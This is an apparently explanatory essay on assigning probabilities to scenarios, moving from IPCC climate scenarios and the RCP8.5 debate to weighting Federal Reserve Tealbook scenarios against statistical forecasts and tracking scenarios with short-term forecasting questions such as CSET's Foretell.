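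The IPCC described six groups of scenarios, three of them versions of A1, as "equally sound". If this means equally likely, the probability of A1 depends on whether equal weights go to the four storylines, which gives 25 percent, or to the six groups, which gives 50 percent. But "sound" may mean only that each scenario is consistent and well constructed, regardless of how likely it is.

### Schneider's case for odds

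Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in the journal *Nature* in 2001 that if experts did not provide probabilities, users would invent them. He argued in *Climate Change* (2006) that a politician choosing between spending on the climate, housing and clean water needs to know how likely a bad outcome is as well as how bad it would be. A ten-kilometre asteroid strike would be catastrophic, but preventing one is not a priority because the odds are about one in 100 million a year.

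Schneider wanted experts to give weights to whole storylines, because the chance of any exact path is zero. In his talks he summarized B1 as "egalitarian sharing" and A1FI, the version of A1 that relies on fossil fuels, as "business as usual/personal gain". He then asked audiences whether B1 was more probable than A1FI. Of the thousands of people he asked, no more than half a dozen chose B1.

The poll supports Schneider's claim that people will rank scenarios whether or not experts do. It is poor evidence for the ranking itself, because he asked a loaded question and people answered publicly, by a show of hands. He had also given A1FI a label that the IPCC had refused to give any of its scenarios.

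Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Nature* that nobody can assign probabilities to social futures as scientists do to natural processes. One difficulty is that people react to forecasts. If experts gave rapid warming a 70 percent chance, governments might cut emissions and prevent it. In *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, Dessai and Hulme (2004) consider this kind of behaviour largely unpredictable.

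Schneider thought natural and social processes differed only in degree. Scientists can check a climate model against the cooling that follows a volcanic eruption, but they can't check its forecast for 2100 until 2100, so some of their confidence is always subjective. He's right, but the difference is still large, because a forecast might change energy policy and can't change the physics of carbon dioxide.

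### What Wigley and Raper assumed

In 2001 the IPCC projected that the world would warm by between 1.4 and 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100, without giving the probability of any part of that range. That July, Wigley and Raper, in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, supplied the missing probabilities. Their calculation had four steps:

1. They gave equal weight to each of 35 emissions scenarios, because the IPCC had not ranked them.
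2. They assumed a 90 percent chance that climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, lies between 1.5 and 4.5°C, with a median of 2.6°C.
3. They chose similar distributions for the carbon cycle, the cooling effect of airborne particles, and the speed at which heat mixes into the deep ocean.
4. They divided the distribution for sensitivity into 25 equally likely parts and each of the other three into five, then ran a simple climate model for every combination: 35 × 25 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 109,375 simulations.

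The median warming was 3.1°C, and the 90 percent interval ran from 1.7 to 4.9°C. Warming had a 1.7 percent chance of falling below the IPCC's range and a 0.6 percent chance of exceeding it.

The extremes are unlikely because each requires several factors, such as emissions and climate sensitivity, to be high or low together. The highest-emissions scenario has a weight of 1/35, or just under 3 percent. Wigley and Raper's distribution implies about a 7 percent chance of a climate sensitivity above 4.2°C, the highest value used to produce the IPCC's range. The chance of both is about 0.2 percent. Other high-emissions scenarios and a less favourable carbon cycle account for the rest of the 0.6 percent.

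In a 2001 press release from NCAR, the American research centre where he worked, Wigley said, "If all scenarios are believed to be equally likely, it's difficult to plan." Yet he had assumed that the emissions scenarios were equally likely. His results for warming were more informative only because far more combinations of assumptions lead to moderate warming than to extreme warming.

Equal weighting also makes the median warming depend on how many versions of each storyline the modellers happened to write. If they had added ten more versions of A2, a high-emissions storyline, the median would have risen without any new evidence. Wigley and Raper acknowledged that equal weighting needed further study. They suspected that some of the high scenarios overstated warming, because ozone pollution in them reached levels that governments would probably act to prevent.

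Wigley and Raper's other assumptions probably made their interval too narrow. They left out climate surprises and possible faults in the structure of their model. They also allowed only a 5 percent chance of a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C, whereas Schneider cites an estimate by Natalia Andronova and Michael Schlesinger that gives a 10 percent chance of 6.8°C or more. Every scenario excluded new climate policies, so the forecast applied only if governments adopted none.

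### Starting from the decision

Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) make a fuller case against relying on consensus probabilities in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They describe climate change as a problem of deep uncertainty, meaning that decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what probabilities to give its inputs, or how to value the outcomes. People also tend to believe the experts whose probabilities suit their own values, so official probabilities might not stop the political guessing that Schneider feared.

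Their alternative begins with the available policies. Analysts test each policy in thousands of possible futures, find those in which it does badly and look for cheap ways to limit the damage. They ask only afterwards how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be to justify a different policy.

In a hypothetical case, a town can build a sea wall for $10 million or a taller one for $16 million. The taller wall would prevent an extra $40 million of damage if the sea rises quickly, and would make no difference otherwise. It is worth the additional $6 million if the chance of a rapid rise is above 6/40, or 15 percent. Two councillors who put the chance at 20 and 60 percent can both vote for the taller wall. If their estimates are 10 and 20 percent, they still have to settle their disagreement about the probability.

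Lempert and colleagues think their approach is in many respects more subjective than the usual one, since analysts and decision-makers choose which futures to remain vulnerable to. They prefer ordinary probability forecasts where science can define the limits of a problem. They worry that people treat any published distribution as a fact about the future, even when it only summarises somebody's assumptions.

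### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The IPCC (2007) still defined scenarios as having no "ascribed likelihoods". Climate modellers then adopted four new pathways, also without probabilities. Each is named for the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. The highest, RCP8.5, assumed a large population, slow income growth, modest improvements in technology and no climate policy.

According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), researchers developed RCP8.5 as a high-emissions scenario, but scientific and popular writing widely described it as business as usual. Readers could make this mistake by treating the highest pathway without climate policy as typical of such pathways, or by treating a future without climate policy as the expected one, although governments were already adopting such policies. Both errors are easy to make when a study shows only RCP8.5 and a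 pathway with deep emissions cuts. Modellers also had a good reason to use RCP8.5 regardless of its likelihood, because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation.

In *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) urged people to stop treating the worst-case scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. RCP8.5 would require roughly a fivefold increase in coal use over the century, but world coal consumption had been almost flat since 2013. Scientific American reported a concern that unrealistic scenarios could make the Paris Agreement's goals look harder to reach than they are.

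Critics of the article had different objections. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, disputed Hausfather's view that continued burning of fossil fuels would probably lead to only about 3°C of warming, rather than the 3 to 5°C usually cited from earlier IPCC projections. A forecast of lower emissions doesn't rule out the higher temperatures, because the climate may be more sensitive than expected. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but thought this would achieve little. Lawrence (2020), in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, rejected the article's proposed remedy as a basis for assessing climate risk.

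Some defenders of RCP8.5 pointed out that total emissions had so far stayed close to it. Critics repeated the comparison with newer pathways and found that two intermediate ones matched near-term emissions much better than the successor to RCP8.5. Near-term emissions can't settle the dispute, because the pathways differ much more later in the century.

The dispute later turned to whether scientists had behaved badly. A reply in *Climate Scenarios and Reality*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, rejects the suggestion that imperfect scenarios amount to a failure of scientific integrity. That seems fair to the modellers, who need a high-emissions scenario to study severe warming. The reply is a weaker defence of authors who presented the results as what would happen without stronger action, because readers had no published probability they could use to correct that claim.

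### Growth forecasts wider than the stories

Forecasts of economic growth, one of the main influences on emissions, were less conservative than the scenarios, whereas RCP8.5 looks like a familiar case of a dramatic scenario alongside more conservative expectations. In 2018 Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus published probability forecasts of growth to 2100, using a survey of experts and a statistical analysis of past growth. Their median forecast was that world income per person would grow by 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

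The median is unremarkable, but the spread is large. If growth follows a bell curve with those values, it has an 80 percent chance of falling between 0.7 and 3.5 percent a year. Over 90 years, the lower rate would nearly double income per person, and the higher one would multiply it by about 22. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, the five scenarios that climate researchers now use, have average growth of roughly 1 to 3 percent, a range that excludes more than a third of the probability.

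So a set of stories can look daring because each describes a very different world, yet still cover too few outcomes. The modellers of 2000 deliberately left out surprises, and similar choices may narrow any set of stories that has to seem reasonable to many contributors. Schneider similarly argued that surveys of experts give a wider range for climate sensitivity than climate models do, and that psychological research on overconfidence suggests the true range is wider still.

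Christensen and colleagues also calculated a more than 35 percent chance that greenhouse gas concentrations would exceed those in RCP8.5. That is hard to reconcile with calling RCP8.5 a worst case, and much of the difference depends on how emissions respond to growth. Schneider explains the connection with an equation from the energy economist Yoichi Kaya:

CO₂ emissions = population × (GDP / population) × (energy / GDP) × (CO₂ / energy)

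When changes are small, the growth rate of emissions is roughly the sum of the growth rates of the four factors. Suppose population grows by 0.4 percent a year and income per person by 2.1 percent, while energy use per dollar falls by 1.5 percent and carbon per unit of energy by 0.5 percent. Emissions then grow by 0.5 percent a year and are about 1.6 times as high after 90 years. If income per person instead grows by 3.2 percent, one standard deviation faster, and nothing else changes, emissions grow by 1.6 percent a year and more than quadruple over the same period.

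Faster growth would probably come with other changes that affect emissions. Schneider notes that richer countries have more money to spend on efficiency and clean energy, and faster innovation could both raise incomes and make solar power cheaper. In the example, if energy use per dollar fell by 2.6 percent a year instead of 1.5, that would cancel the effect of the extra growth on emissions. The wide range for growth is therefore stronger evidence than the 35 percent chance of exceeding RCP8.5, which depends on further assumptions about energy and policy.

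### The newest scenarios

The IPCC's 2021 report described the likelihood of the highest-emissions scenarios as low, given recent developments in energy, but did not put a number on it. The scenario designers for CMIP7, the newest generation of climate models, went further and judged the emissions of RCP8.5's successor implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions trends. Their new high scenario has lower emissions and assumes that countries abandon existing climate policies.

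The seven CMIP7 scenarios still have no numerical probabilities, although calling a pathway implausible is a judgment about its likelihood. Users now know that the designers think the old high scenario is very improbable, but not whether the new one has a 1 percent or a 15 percent chance. Readers may mistake the new high scenario for the expected result of current policy, as they did with RCP8.5.

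Other researchers have attached probabilities. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, asked experts to forecast emissions, allowing for the policies they expected governments to adopt. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency used the institute's projections to estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Investors also need probabilities to value companies and property, and the EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) addresses that need.

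### Who needs the weights

van Vuuren (2008) describes the two main approaches to uncertainty about emissions as alternative stories and full probability distributions. Dessai and Hulme had proposed combining them, and the IPCC now does so in part, by giving a probability range for warming within each scenario but no weights for the scenarios themselves. In its 2021 report, the 90 percent range for warming by the end of the century, compared with the late 19th century, is 2.1 to 3.5°C on an intermediate pathway and 3.3 to 5.7°C on the highest.

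Suppose an engineer is designing a railway that would fail if warming exceeded 3.5°C. The chance of that is about 5 percent on the intermediate pathway and about 90 percent on the highest. If these are the only two possible pathways and the highest has a weight of 2 percent, the overall risk is about 7 percent. With a weight of 20 percent it is 22 percent, and with a weight of 40 percent it is 39 percent. The engineer can't use the IPCC's ranges to decide which of these risks to plan for. If experts give no weights, the engineer has to guess them, and may not realise that basing the design on RCP8.5 amounts to giving it a weight of 100 percent.

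Publishing weights has a different drawback for a government setting climate policy, because its policy can change how likely each pathway is. A ministry told only that the railway has a 22 percent chance of failing can't see how much that risk would fall if countries cut emissions. The two conditional figures, 5 and 90 percent, show how much the choice of pathway matters. A weight of 2 percent might also lead officials to ignore the highest pathway altogether, as the first scenario planners feared.

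Dessai and Hulme conclude that the usefulness of probabilities depends heavily on the decision. An engineer has almost no influence on world emissions and needs the best available probabilities, however rough. Negotiators at a climate conference help determine how likely each scenario is, so they need to see the scenarios separately before anyone averages them.

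## Matching central bank scenarios to a statistical forecast

Unlike the engineer in the climate example, central banks also use statistical forecasts of the quantities in their scenarios, such as growth over the next year, and these forecasts are a possible source of scenario weights. Before each meeting of the committee that sets American interest rates, Federal Reserve staff prepare a briefing document called the Tealbook. It contains the staff's main projection, called the baseline, and several alternative scenarios based on different assumptions. In December 2018, the baseline projected economic growth of 2.4 percent in 2019. In one alternative, a fall in financial markets led to a recession and the economy shrank by 0.7 percent. In another, better supply conditions raised growth to 3.1 percent.

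*Alternative Scenarios at the Federal Reserve from 1968 to 2020* (Herbst, Konzem and Scofield, 2026) documents 1,265 of these scenarios. The most accurate ones often anticipated a major development even when they got its size wrong.

### Paths without probabilities

The 2018 Tealbook describes risk in two ways that have no formal connection, as Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*. The scenarios explain how a recession might start, while a separate chart shows how likely various growth rates are, but not what might cause them. Neither gives the probability of a particular scenario, such as the financial recession.

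The Tealbook shows a band of uncertainty around the baseline but only a single line for each alternative. One reason is that a scenario is meant to explain how a shock would spread through the economy. Another is that most of the models are linear or nearly so, meaning that a shock twice as large has twice the effect, whatever state the economy is in. In such a model, the spread of outcomes around a recession looks much like the spread around the baseline, so a band for each scenario would add little. It could also mislead, because in real financial crises falling asset prices force banks to lend less, which pushes prices down further.

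Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used their own judgment to assign weights to their scenarios in a briefing document called the Blackbook. Other central banks have avoided this. In April 2025, the Bank of Canada replaced its baseline forecast with two scenarios because it was so uncertain about American trade policy, and it didn't give a probability for either.

### Turning one number into a distribution

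In *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*, Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025) weight a set of scenarios so that their combination is as close as possible to a statistical forecast, which they call the reference. This requires a full distribution for each scenario, so they first build each distribution from a single number.

They start with the baseline density, p₀(y), which shows how likely each growth rate y is relative to the others. The Tealbook supplies a central forecast and a 70 percent interval, and they fit a smooth curve to those figures. For each scenario j, they then look for the density pⱼ that matches the scenario's stated figures and otherwise stays as close as possible to the baseline. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

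KL = ∫ pⱼ(y) × log(pⱼ(y) / p₀(y)) dy

In words, this is the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, averaged over outcomes drawn from the scenario. It is zero when the densities are identical. The closest density always has the form:

pⱼ(y) = k × e^(τ × s(y)) × p₀(y)

Here s(y) is the quantity whose average the scenario fixes, τ (tau) is the strength of the tilt, and k makes the total probability equal to one. Statisticians call this method entropic tilting.

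If the scenario gives a mean, s(y) is simply y. Suppose the baseline is a bell curve with a mean of 2.5 percent and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a scenario has mean growth of 3.5 percent. Apart from a constant, the baseline density is e^(−(y − 2.5)²/4.5), where 4.5 is twice the variance of 2.25. Multiplying by e^(τy) adds τy to the exponent, which can be rearranged:

−(y − 2.5)²/4.5 + τy = −(y − (2.5 + 2.25τ))²/4.5 + a constant

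The result is another bell curve with the same standard deviation and a mean of 2.5 + 2.25τ. A mean of 3.5 requires τ = 1/2.25, or about 0.44. The ratio of the new probability density to the baseline density is then multiplied by about 1.56 (e^0.44) for each extra percentage point of growth, and the chance of growth above 4 percent rises from 16 to 37 percent.

Tilting a forecast to match a stated median creates a sudden jump in the density at that median, because it multiplies the density below the median by one constant and the density above it by another. In the example, 75 percent of the baseline's probability lies below 3.5 percent. To make 3.5 percent the median, tilting multiplies the density below it by 0.67 and the density above it by 1.98.

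In their 2025 paper, Adrian and colleagues treated the Tealbook's figures as medians. The recession scenario for 2019 shows the problem with this. After tilting, its 15th percentile for growth is −1.0 percent, its median −0.6 percent and its 85th percentile 3.1 percent. A recession scenario should hardly include a 15 percent chance of growth above 3 percent, but this one does because half of its probability still follows the shape of a baseline in which the economy grows normally. In their 2026 paper, they instead shifted the whole baseline curve to the scenario's figure, which for a bell curve is the same as tilting the mean. They would prefer central banks to produce a full distribution for each scenario, using a model that suits it.

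### Telling two forecasts apart

The next step is to combine the densities with weights α₀, α₁ and so on, in the same way as the basic mixture formula combines means:

f(y) = α₀p₀(y) + α₁p₁(y) + … + αⱼpⱼ(y)

To compare this mixture f with the reference p, imagine that a coin toss decides which of the two will generate a growth rate. An observer who sees only the growth rate should give a probability of f(y)/(f(y) + p(y)) that it came from the mixture. The expected misclassification rate is the average of that probability when the growth rate really came from the reference:

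π = ∫ p(y) × f(y) / (f(y) + p(y)) dy

The rate is 0.5 if the two distributions are identical and approaches zero if they barely overlap. Most of this range indicates a poor match. The two bell curves in the tilting example are a point of growth apart and still have a rate of about 0.45. Bell curves one standard deviation apart have a rate of 0.40, and Adrian and colleagues treat anything lower as a strong sign of disagreement.

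A computer then finds the weights that maximise:

log π + ε × (log α₀ + log α₁ + … + log αⱼ)

The second part, in which ε is a very small number, keeps any weight from falling to zero. Without it, one of two nearly identical scenarios might get all of their combined weight, and a tiny change in the figures could move it to the other. The researchers also require the baseline to have at least as much weight as any single alternative, since staff intend it as the central projection.

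Even the best weights can't produce a good match if the scenarios leave out something important. Adrian and colleagues therefore add an artificial "backstop" scenario that is deliberately wide:

- its median is the median of the scenarios' medians;
- its 15th percentile is the lowest of their 15th percentiles;
- its 85th percentile is the highest of their 85th percentiles.

If the backstop, which has no story, gets a large weight, the written scenarios are probably too similar to cover the range of outcomes in the reference forecast. Staff then have to work out which story is missing.

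### December 2007

The recession of the global financial crisis began in December 2007, although nobody could be sure of that at the time. That month's baseline forecast was for the American economy to grow by 1.3 percent in 2008. The first column of weights comes from the 2025 paper, which used a New York Fed model as its reference. The model estimates the range of possible growth from financial conditions. It did not exist in 2007, so in 2026 the researchers used two forecasts from the time, the New York Fed staff's judgment in the Blackbook and the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

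| Scenario | Growth in 2008 | Weight, later model | Weight, New York Fed staff | Weight, professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.3% | 27% | 24% | 31% |
| Greater housing correction | 0.9% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Credit crunch | −0.4% | 8% | 24% | 1% |
| Stronger domestic demand | 1.7% | 4% | 24% | 31% |
| Better exports, or more room to grow | 1.9% | 27% | 24% | 31% |
| Greater cost pressure | 1.2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
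| Interest rates follow market expectations | 1.6% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Backstop | 1.4% | 27% | not used | not used |
| Misclassification rate | | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The backstop's weight of 27 percent in the 2025 analysis is a sign that the scenarios covered too narrow a range. The later model gave a 10 percent chance of growth below −1.7 percent, while the worst scenario had growth of −0.4 percent. The economy shrank by more than 2 percent during 2008. The credit crunch scenario from Federal Reserve staff identified the right kind of danger but was far too mild. The staff also built every scenario with the same model, which lacked the feedback between falling asset prices and lending that makes a financial crisis severe.

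The weight on the credit crunch ranges from 1 to 24 percent, depending on the reference forecast. The researchers converted both forecasts to growth over the four quarters of 2008. On that measure, the New York Fed staff gave a 25 percent chance that the economy would shrink, and the professional forecasters gave 7 percent. The staff dealt with bond traders every day and supervised the largest banks, so they could see strains in lending that did not yet show in the economic statistics.

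The scenarios matched the professional forecasters' forecast slightly better than the statistical one, even though the professional forecasters were less accurate about 2008. Their forecast was easier to match because it included so little risk of a downturn, and by that standard the scenarios were not optimistic enough. A high misclassification rate shows only that the scenarios agree with the reference forecast, which may be wrong.

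The housing scenario got no more than 2 percent of the weight in any column, although the crisis grew out of the American housing market. Its growth forecast was so close to the baseline's that it did little to match the bad outcomes in the reference. Its weight is clearly not the probability that house prices would fall further than staff expected. Each column also contains a group of equal weights, because the rule about the baseline prevented some scenarios from getting more weight than the baseline.

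Adrian and colleagues (2026) say the weights are probabilities only if a single model produces the baseline, the scenarios and the reference, and the scenarios' assumptions are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Real scenarios rarely meet these conditions. In the 2007 set, for example, the scenario with better exports also assumed stronger domestic demand, so it overlapped with another scenario.

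### December 2018

The economy was much calmer in December 2018, and the scenarios matched the references better. The New York Fed model again served as a reference, this time alongside a model that the Federal Reserve Board used in the Tealbook.

| Scenario | Growth in 2019 | New York model, 2025 paper | New York model, 2026 paper | New York model, with inflation | Board's model, 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
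| Baseline | 2.4% | 64% | 48% | 38% | 87% |
| Financial recession | −0.7% | 4% | 7% | 6% | 0.3% |
| Stronger supply | 3.1% | 4% | 15% | 15% | 9% |
| Supply constraints | 2.4% | not used | not used | 1% | not used |
| Greater sensitivity to interest rates | 1.5% | 11% | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Foreign slowdown | 1.6% | 10% | 17% | 38% | 2% |
| Backstop | 1.6% | 8% | not used | not used | not used |
| Misclassification rate | | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

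According to the introduction to the 2025 paper, the Tealbook lacked a very negative scenario in both 2007 and 2018. The results support this much more strongly for 2007. In 2018 the set already included a recession, and the backstop got only 8 percent. The mixture came close to the reference, though it gave less probability to a shrinking economy.

The first two columns of weights use the same New York Fed model and the same staff scenarios, but the baseline's weight falls from 64 to 48 percent. Two seemingly technical changes between the papers caused this drop. The researchers removed the backstop and changed how they turned the Tealbook's figures into distributions.

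Adding inflation changes the weights even more. The New York Fed model's inflation forecast was lower than the baseline's, and the foreign slowdown scenario combined weak growth with low inflation, so that scenario's weight rose from 17 to 38 percent. The weight on the scenario with greater sensitivity to interest rates fell from 13 to 3 percent. A committee member who read these weights as probabilities would think a foreign slowdown had become more than twice as likely, although conditions abroad had not changed.

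### A future that the reference leaves out

Recessions have happened many times, so a model fitted to past data includes them, but it does not include a transformation without precedent. Suppose the reference is the baseline curve from the tilting example, and a forecaster has two scenarios. The first is an ordinary world that matches this curve exactly. The second is the transformed world used earlier to compare means and medians, with growth of 9 to 11 percent.

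The reference gives growth above 9 percent a probability of less than one in 100,000. If the transformed world has weight w, the mixture is therefore equal to (1 − w) times the reference almost everywhere that the reference has any probability. The misclassification rate simplifies to:

π = (1 − w) / (2 − w)

This is 0.5 when w is zero and falls as w rises. A forecaster who gives the transformed world 14 percent gets a rate of 0.46. The best weight is zero, or about half a percent with the 2025 paper's usual value of ε. That half percent comes entirely from the term that keeps weights above zero. The best weight would be the same if growth in the transformed world were 30 percent, or if the arguments for a transformation were much better. A reference with fatter tails would allow a little more weight, but only because of the shape of its curve.

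The check for missing scenarios has the same weakness. If the forecaster left out the transformed world, a set containing only the ordinary world would match the reference perfectly. The misclassification rate would be 0.5, and the method would classify the set as complete.

Tilting also fails for such a scenario. In the 2025 paper, Adrian and colleagues represent a distribution by a million random draws and tilt it by giving some draws more weight than others. A million draws from the example's baseline would usually all fall below 10 percent, so no weighting could raise their average to 10 percent. For a scenario that far from the baseline, Adrian and colleagues suggest assessing the full distribution directly.

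Because the method compares only numbers, it can give a high weight to a scenario that describes dramatic change but has an ordinary growth rate. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of 3.3 percent even with rapid AI progress, and a scenario with that figure fits easily within the example's reference forecast. It would get the same weight as a story about cheap oil with the same distribution of growth, even if one story was likelier than the other. The researchers had a similar problem in 2007, when the scenarios for better exports and for more room to grow both had growth of 1.9 percent. The method could not distinguish them, so the researchers left one out.

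### Changing the reference or the weights

Adrian and colleagues recognise that a model can understate extreme risks. They advise users who think theirs does to supply a different reference, and they see a low weight in such a case as a sign of the reference's limits rather than evidence that the scenario is implausible. In the example, the user could build a reference that gives the transformed world a probability of 10 percent and the ordinary world 90 percent. The method would then return weights very close to those, but the 10 percent would only be the user's own assumption. A new reference adds information only if it comes from another source, such as a survey of experts or market prices.

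When people disagree about the reference, the researchers recommend calculating the weights under each candidate and reporting the range. Policymakers in 2007 would have seen that the credit crunch scenario had a weight of 1 percent if they trusted the professional forecasters and 24 percent if they trusted the New York staff. They could then have discussed why the two differed, and would probably have raised the strains in lending.

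Users can also favour a scenario by giving it a larger ε, which acts as a prior. In the example, raising the transformed world's weight to 14 percent requires an ε about 35 times the usual value. The researchers suggest that members of a policy committee could each bring their own priors. Colleagues could then see each member's judgments, but for an unprecedented event those judgments would determine almost the whole result.

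It may be simpler to reverse the procedure and let users adjust the statistical forecast with scenario weights they choose themselves. The mixture formula works with any weights. The 2025 paper argues that such judgment can be especially valuable after an unexpected structural change in the economy, because experts can respond before anyone has built a suitable model.

Central banks have begun to try the method with other references. Lhuissier (2026), in *Towards a method for guiding monetary policy in times of great uncertainty*, weights the June 2025 scenarios of the euro area's central banks to help guide interest rates, using the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters as his reference. A Bank of England team applied the method to the three scenarios that replaced the Bank's baseline in April 2026, when a crisis in the Middle East had made energy prices very uncertain.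 Adrian and colleagues report that, at a three-year horizon, the team's weighted scenarios captured about 87 percent of the inflation risk in a survey.

Using the weights to set interest rates raises a problem like the one Grübler and Nakicenovic saw in climate forecasts. Each scenario's weight depends on the central bank response it assumes, and cutting interest rates because a recession looks likely may make the recession less likely. Adrian and colleagues therefore warn against working out the best interest rates for each scenario and then averaging them.

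Bank regulators don't need to assign probability weights when they test whether lenders would survive a severe recession, because they choose the recession for its severity. A finance ministry could likewise test its budget against a transformed economy by asking what would happen to tax revenue if most income came from capital instead of wages.

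## Linking scenarios to short-term forecasting questions

A finance ministry can test its budget against a transformed economy without knowing how likely the transformation is. But to decide how much to spend preparing for it, the ministry needs an estimate of that likelihood, and no statistical model provides one for a future decades away. Forecasts of next year's events are more reliable. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), the national security researcher J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed using short-term forecasts to judge which distant scenario is becoming more likely.

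### Clusters of questions

Scoblic and Tetlock thought scenarios cover too many futures to act on, while a good forecast answers a question too narrow to guide strategy. For example, RAND had just published four scenarios for China in 2050. "Triumphant China" dominates most fields, "Ascendant China" is the leading power in Asia and some other regions, "Stagnant China" has low growth and social unrest, and "Imploding China" faces a crisis that threatens its existence. A defence ministry can't tell from this list what to buy. Asking forecasters which scenario will happen wouldn't help much either, since even the best do little better than chance on events three to five years away.

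Their proposal has four steps:

1. Write scenarios that differ widely from one another.
2. For each scenario, find events in the near future that would be likelier if that scenario were on its way, and turn them into precise questions.
3. Ask skilled forecasters for the probability of each event.
4. Revise the view of the scenarios as the forecasts change and the questions resolve, then write new questions.

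Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone able to see the future could answer it without asking what the words mean. For the Triumphant China scenario, Scoblic and Tetlock suggested asking whether China would control the Taiwanese-held island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023, and when its state television network would have more weekly viewers in Africa than the American government's broadcaster, Voice of America.

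The first two questions have resolved. Taiwan kept the island, and China grew by about 5 percent. These answers were not very informative, because even a China on its way to triumph probably wouldn't have seized an island within weeks of the article's publication or doubled its growth rate. Suppose analysts had given Triumphant China a weight of 25 percent, and had put the chance of growth above 10 percent at 4 percent in that scenario and 1 percent in the others. Such growth would have raised the scenario's weight to 57 percent, but its absence lowers the weight only to about 24 percent. On the television question, the Chinese network could overtake Voice of America without any change in China's power, because the Trump administration put nearly all of Voice of America's staff on leave in March 2025.

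Scoblic and Tetlock recommend a varied cluster of questions because any one indicator can mislead. If forecasters raised their estimate of the probability of China taking Taiwan from 10 to 20 percent, the US Navy would want to know at once, but that change alone shouldn't settle a forecast of what China will be like in 2050.

American intelligence analysts have used lists of warning signs, such as large troop manoeuvres, since the early 1960s. But people who have a scenario in mind tend to see evidence for it, and they are poor at recognising which events matter. A study of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s found that diplomats often misjudged the historical importance of the events they reported. Precise forecasting questions leave less room to reinterpret events, and a rising forecast can give a warning before the event happens.

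### How an answer changes a scenario's weight

Suppose a scenario has a weight of 14 percent, and an indicator has an 80 percent chance of occurring if that scenario is on its way and a 20 percent chance otherwise. The overall chance of the indicator is:

0.14 × 0.8 + 0.86 × 0.2 = 0.284

If the indicator occurs, the scenario's new weight is its share of that total, 0.112/0.284, or about 39 percent. If the indicator doesn't occur, the new weight is 0.028/0.716, or about 4 percent. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, equals the original weight:

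0.284 × 39.4 + 0.716 × 3.9 ≈ 14 percent

If this scenario is the transformed world of the earlier growth example, mean growth in the forecast would rise from 3.5 to 5.4 percent and median growth from 2.7 to 3.8 percent if the indicator occurred. If it did not, the mean would fall to 2.7 percent and the median to 2.5 percent. A forecaster with a conservative median can therefore say in advance which event would change that median, and by how much.

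The scenario's weight can also change before the question resolves. If forecasters raise the indicator's probability from 28 to 60 percent, the weight should rise to 0.6 × 39.4 + 0.4 × 3.9, or about 25 percent. This assumes that whatever changed their minds affects the scenario's probability only through the indicator.

If three indicators of this strength all occurred and were independent within each scenario, they would raise the weight from 14 to 91 percent. If all three measured the same development, the correct figure would still be 39 percent. A varied cluster of questions makes an analyst less likely to count the same development three times, but it is still easy to overestimate how independent questions on different subjects are.

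### Foretell's three versions of 2025

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University built a simpler version of the proposal in 2020. Its Foretell project had about 1,000 registered forecasters, most of them graduate students. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes how the project connected their forecasts to three scenarios for 2025.

| Scenario | US–China tensions | American AI industry | Other features |
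|---|---|---|---|
| Tense Economic-Security Balance | Rise | Booms | The Defense Department and AI companies are deeply divided |
| Virtually Integrated | Fall | Booms | Companies employ remote workers around the world |
| Domestic & Securitized | Rise | Declines | The industry relies more on defence money |

The researchers left out a fourth combination, falling tensions and a declining industry, because the experts they consulted led them to think it unlikely.

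Nobody can observe "tensions" directly, so Page and colleagues looked for data that would reflect them, such as the value of trade between the two countries. A curve fitted to past data projected trade of about $647 billion in 2021, while the crowd forecast $505 billion. They divided the $142 billion difference by the width of the projection's 95 percent interval, $156 billion, to get a "trend departure" of 0.9. Dividing by the interval makes different kinds of data comparable, because the same fall is more surprising in a steady series than in an erratic one.

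Page and colleagues combined trade with three other measures of tension. The departure from trend was 1.1 for visas for Chinese citizens of extraordinary ability, 0.5 for unfavourable American opinion of China, and zero for Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. The average across all four measures was 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and incursions a tenth would have raised it to 0.8. The crowd also expected the Defense Department to spend more on AI research than the trend implied. Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were about equally likely, and that both were more likely than Virtually Integrated.

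The largest departure, 5.2 for remote software jobs, pointed the other way, towards Virtually Integrated. A plain average of the predictors, counting those that point away from a scenario as negative, gives Virtually Integrated about 0.9, Tense Economic-Security Balance 0.3 and Domestic & Securitized −0.9. Page and colleagues chose not to average at this level because, with so few predictors, it would magnify any mistakes in selecting and weighting them. That was reasonable, since the pandemic had increased remote programming for reasons that had little to do with China. But it left the ranking of the scenarios to judgment. Besides a trend departure, the update in the worked example requires the probability of such a departure in each scenario, which the researchers didn't estimate.

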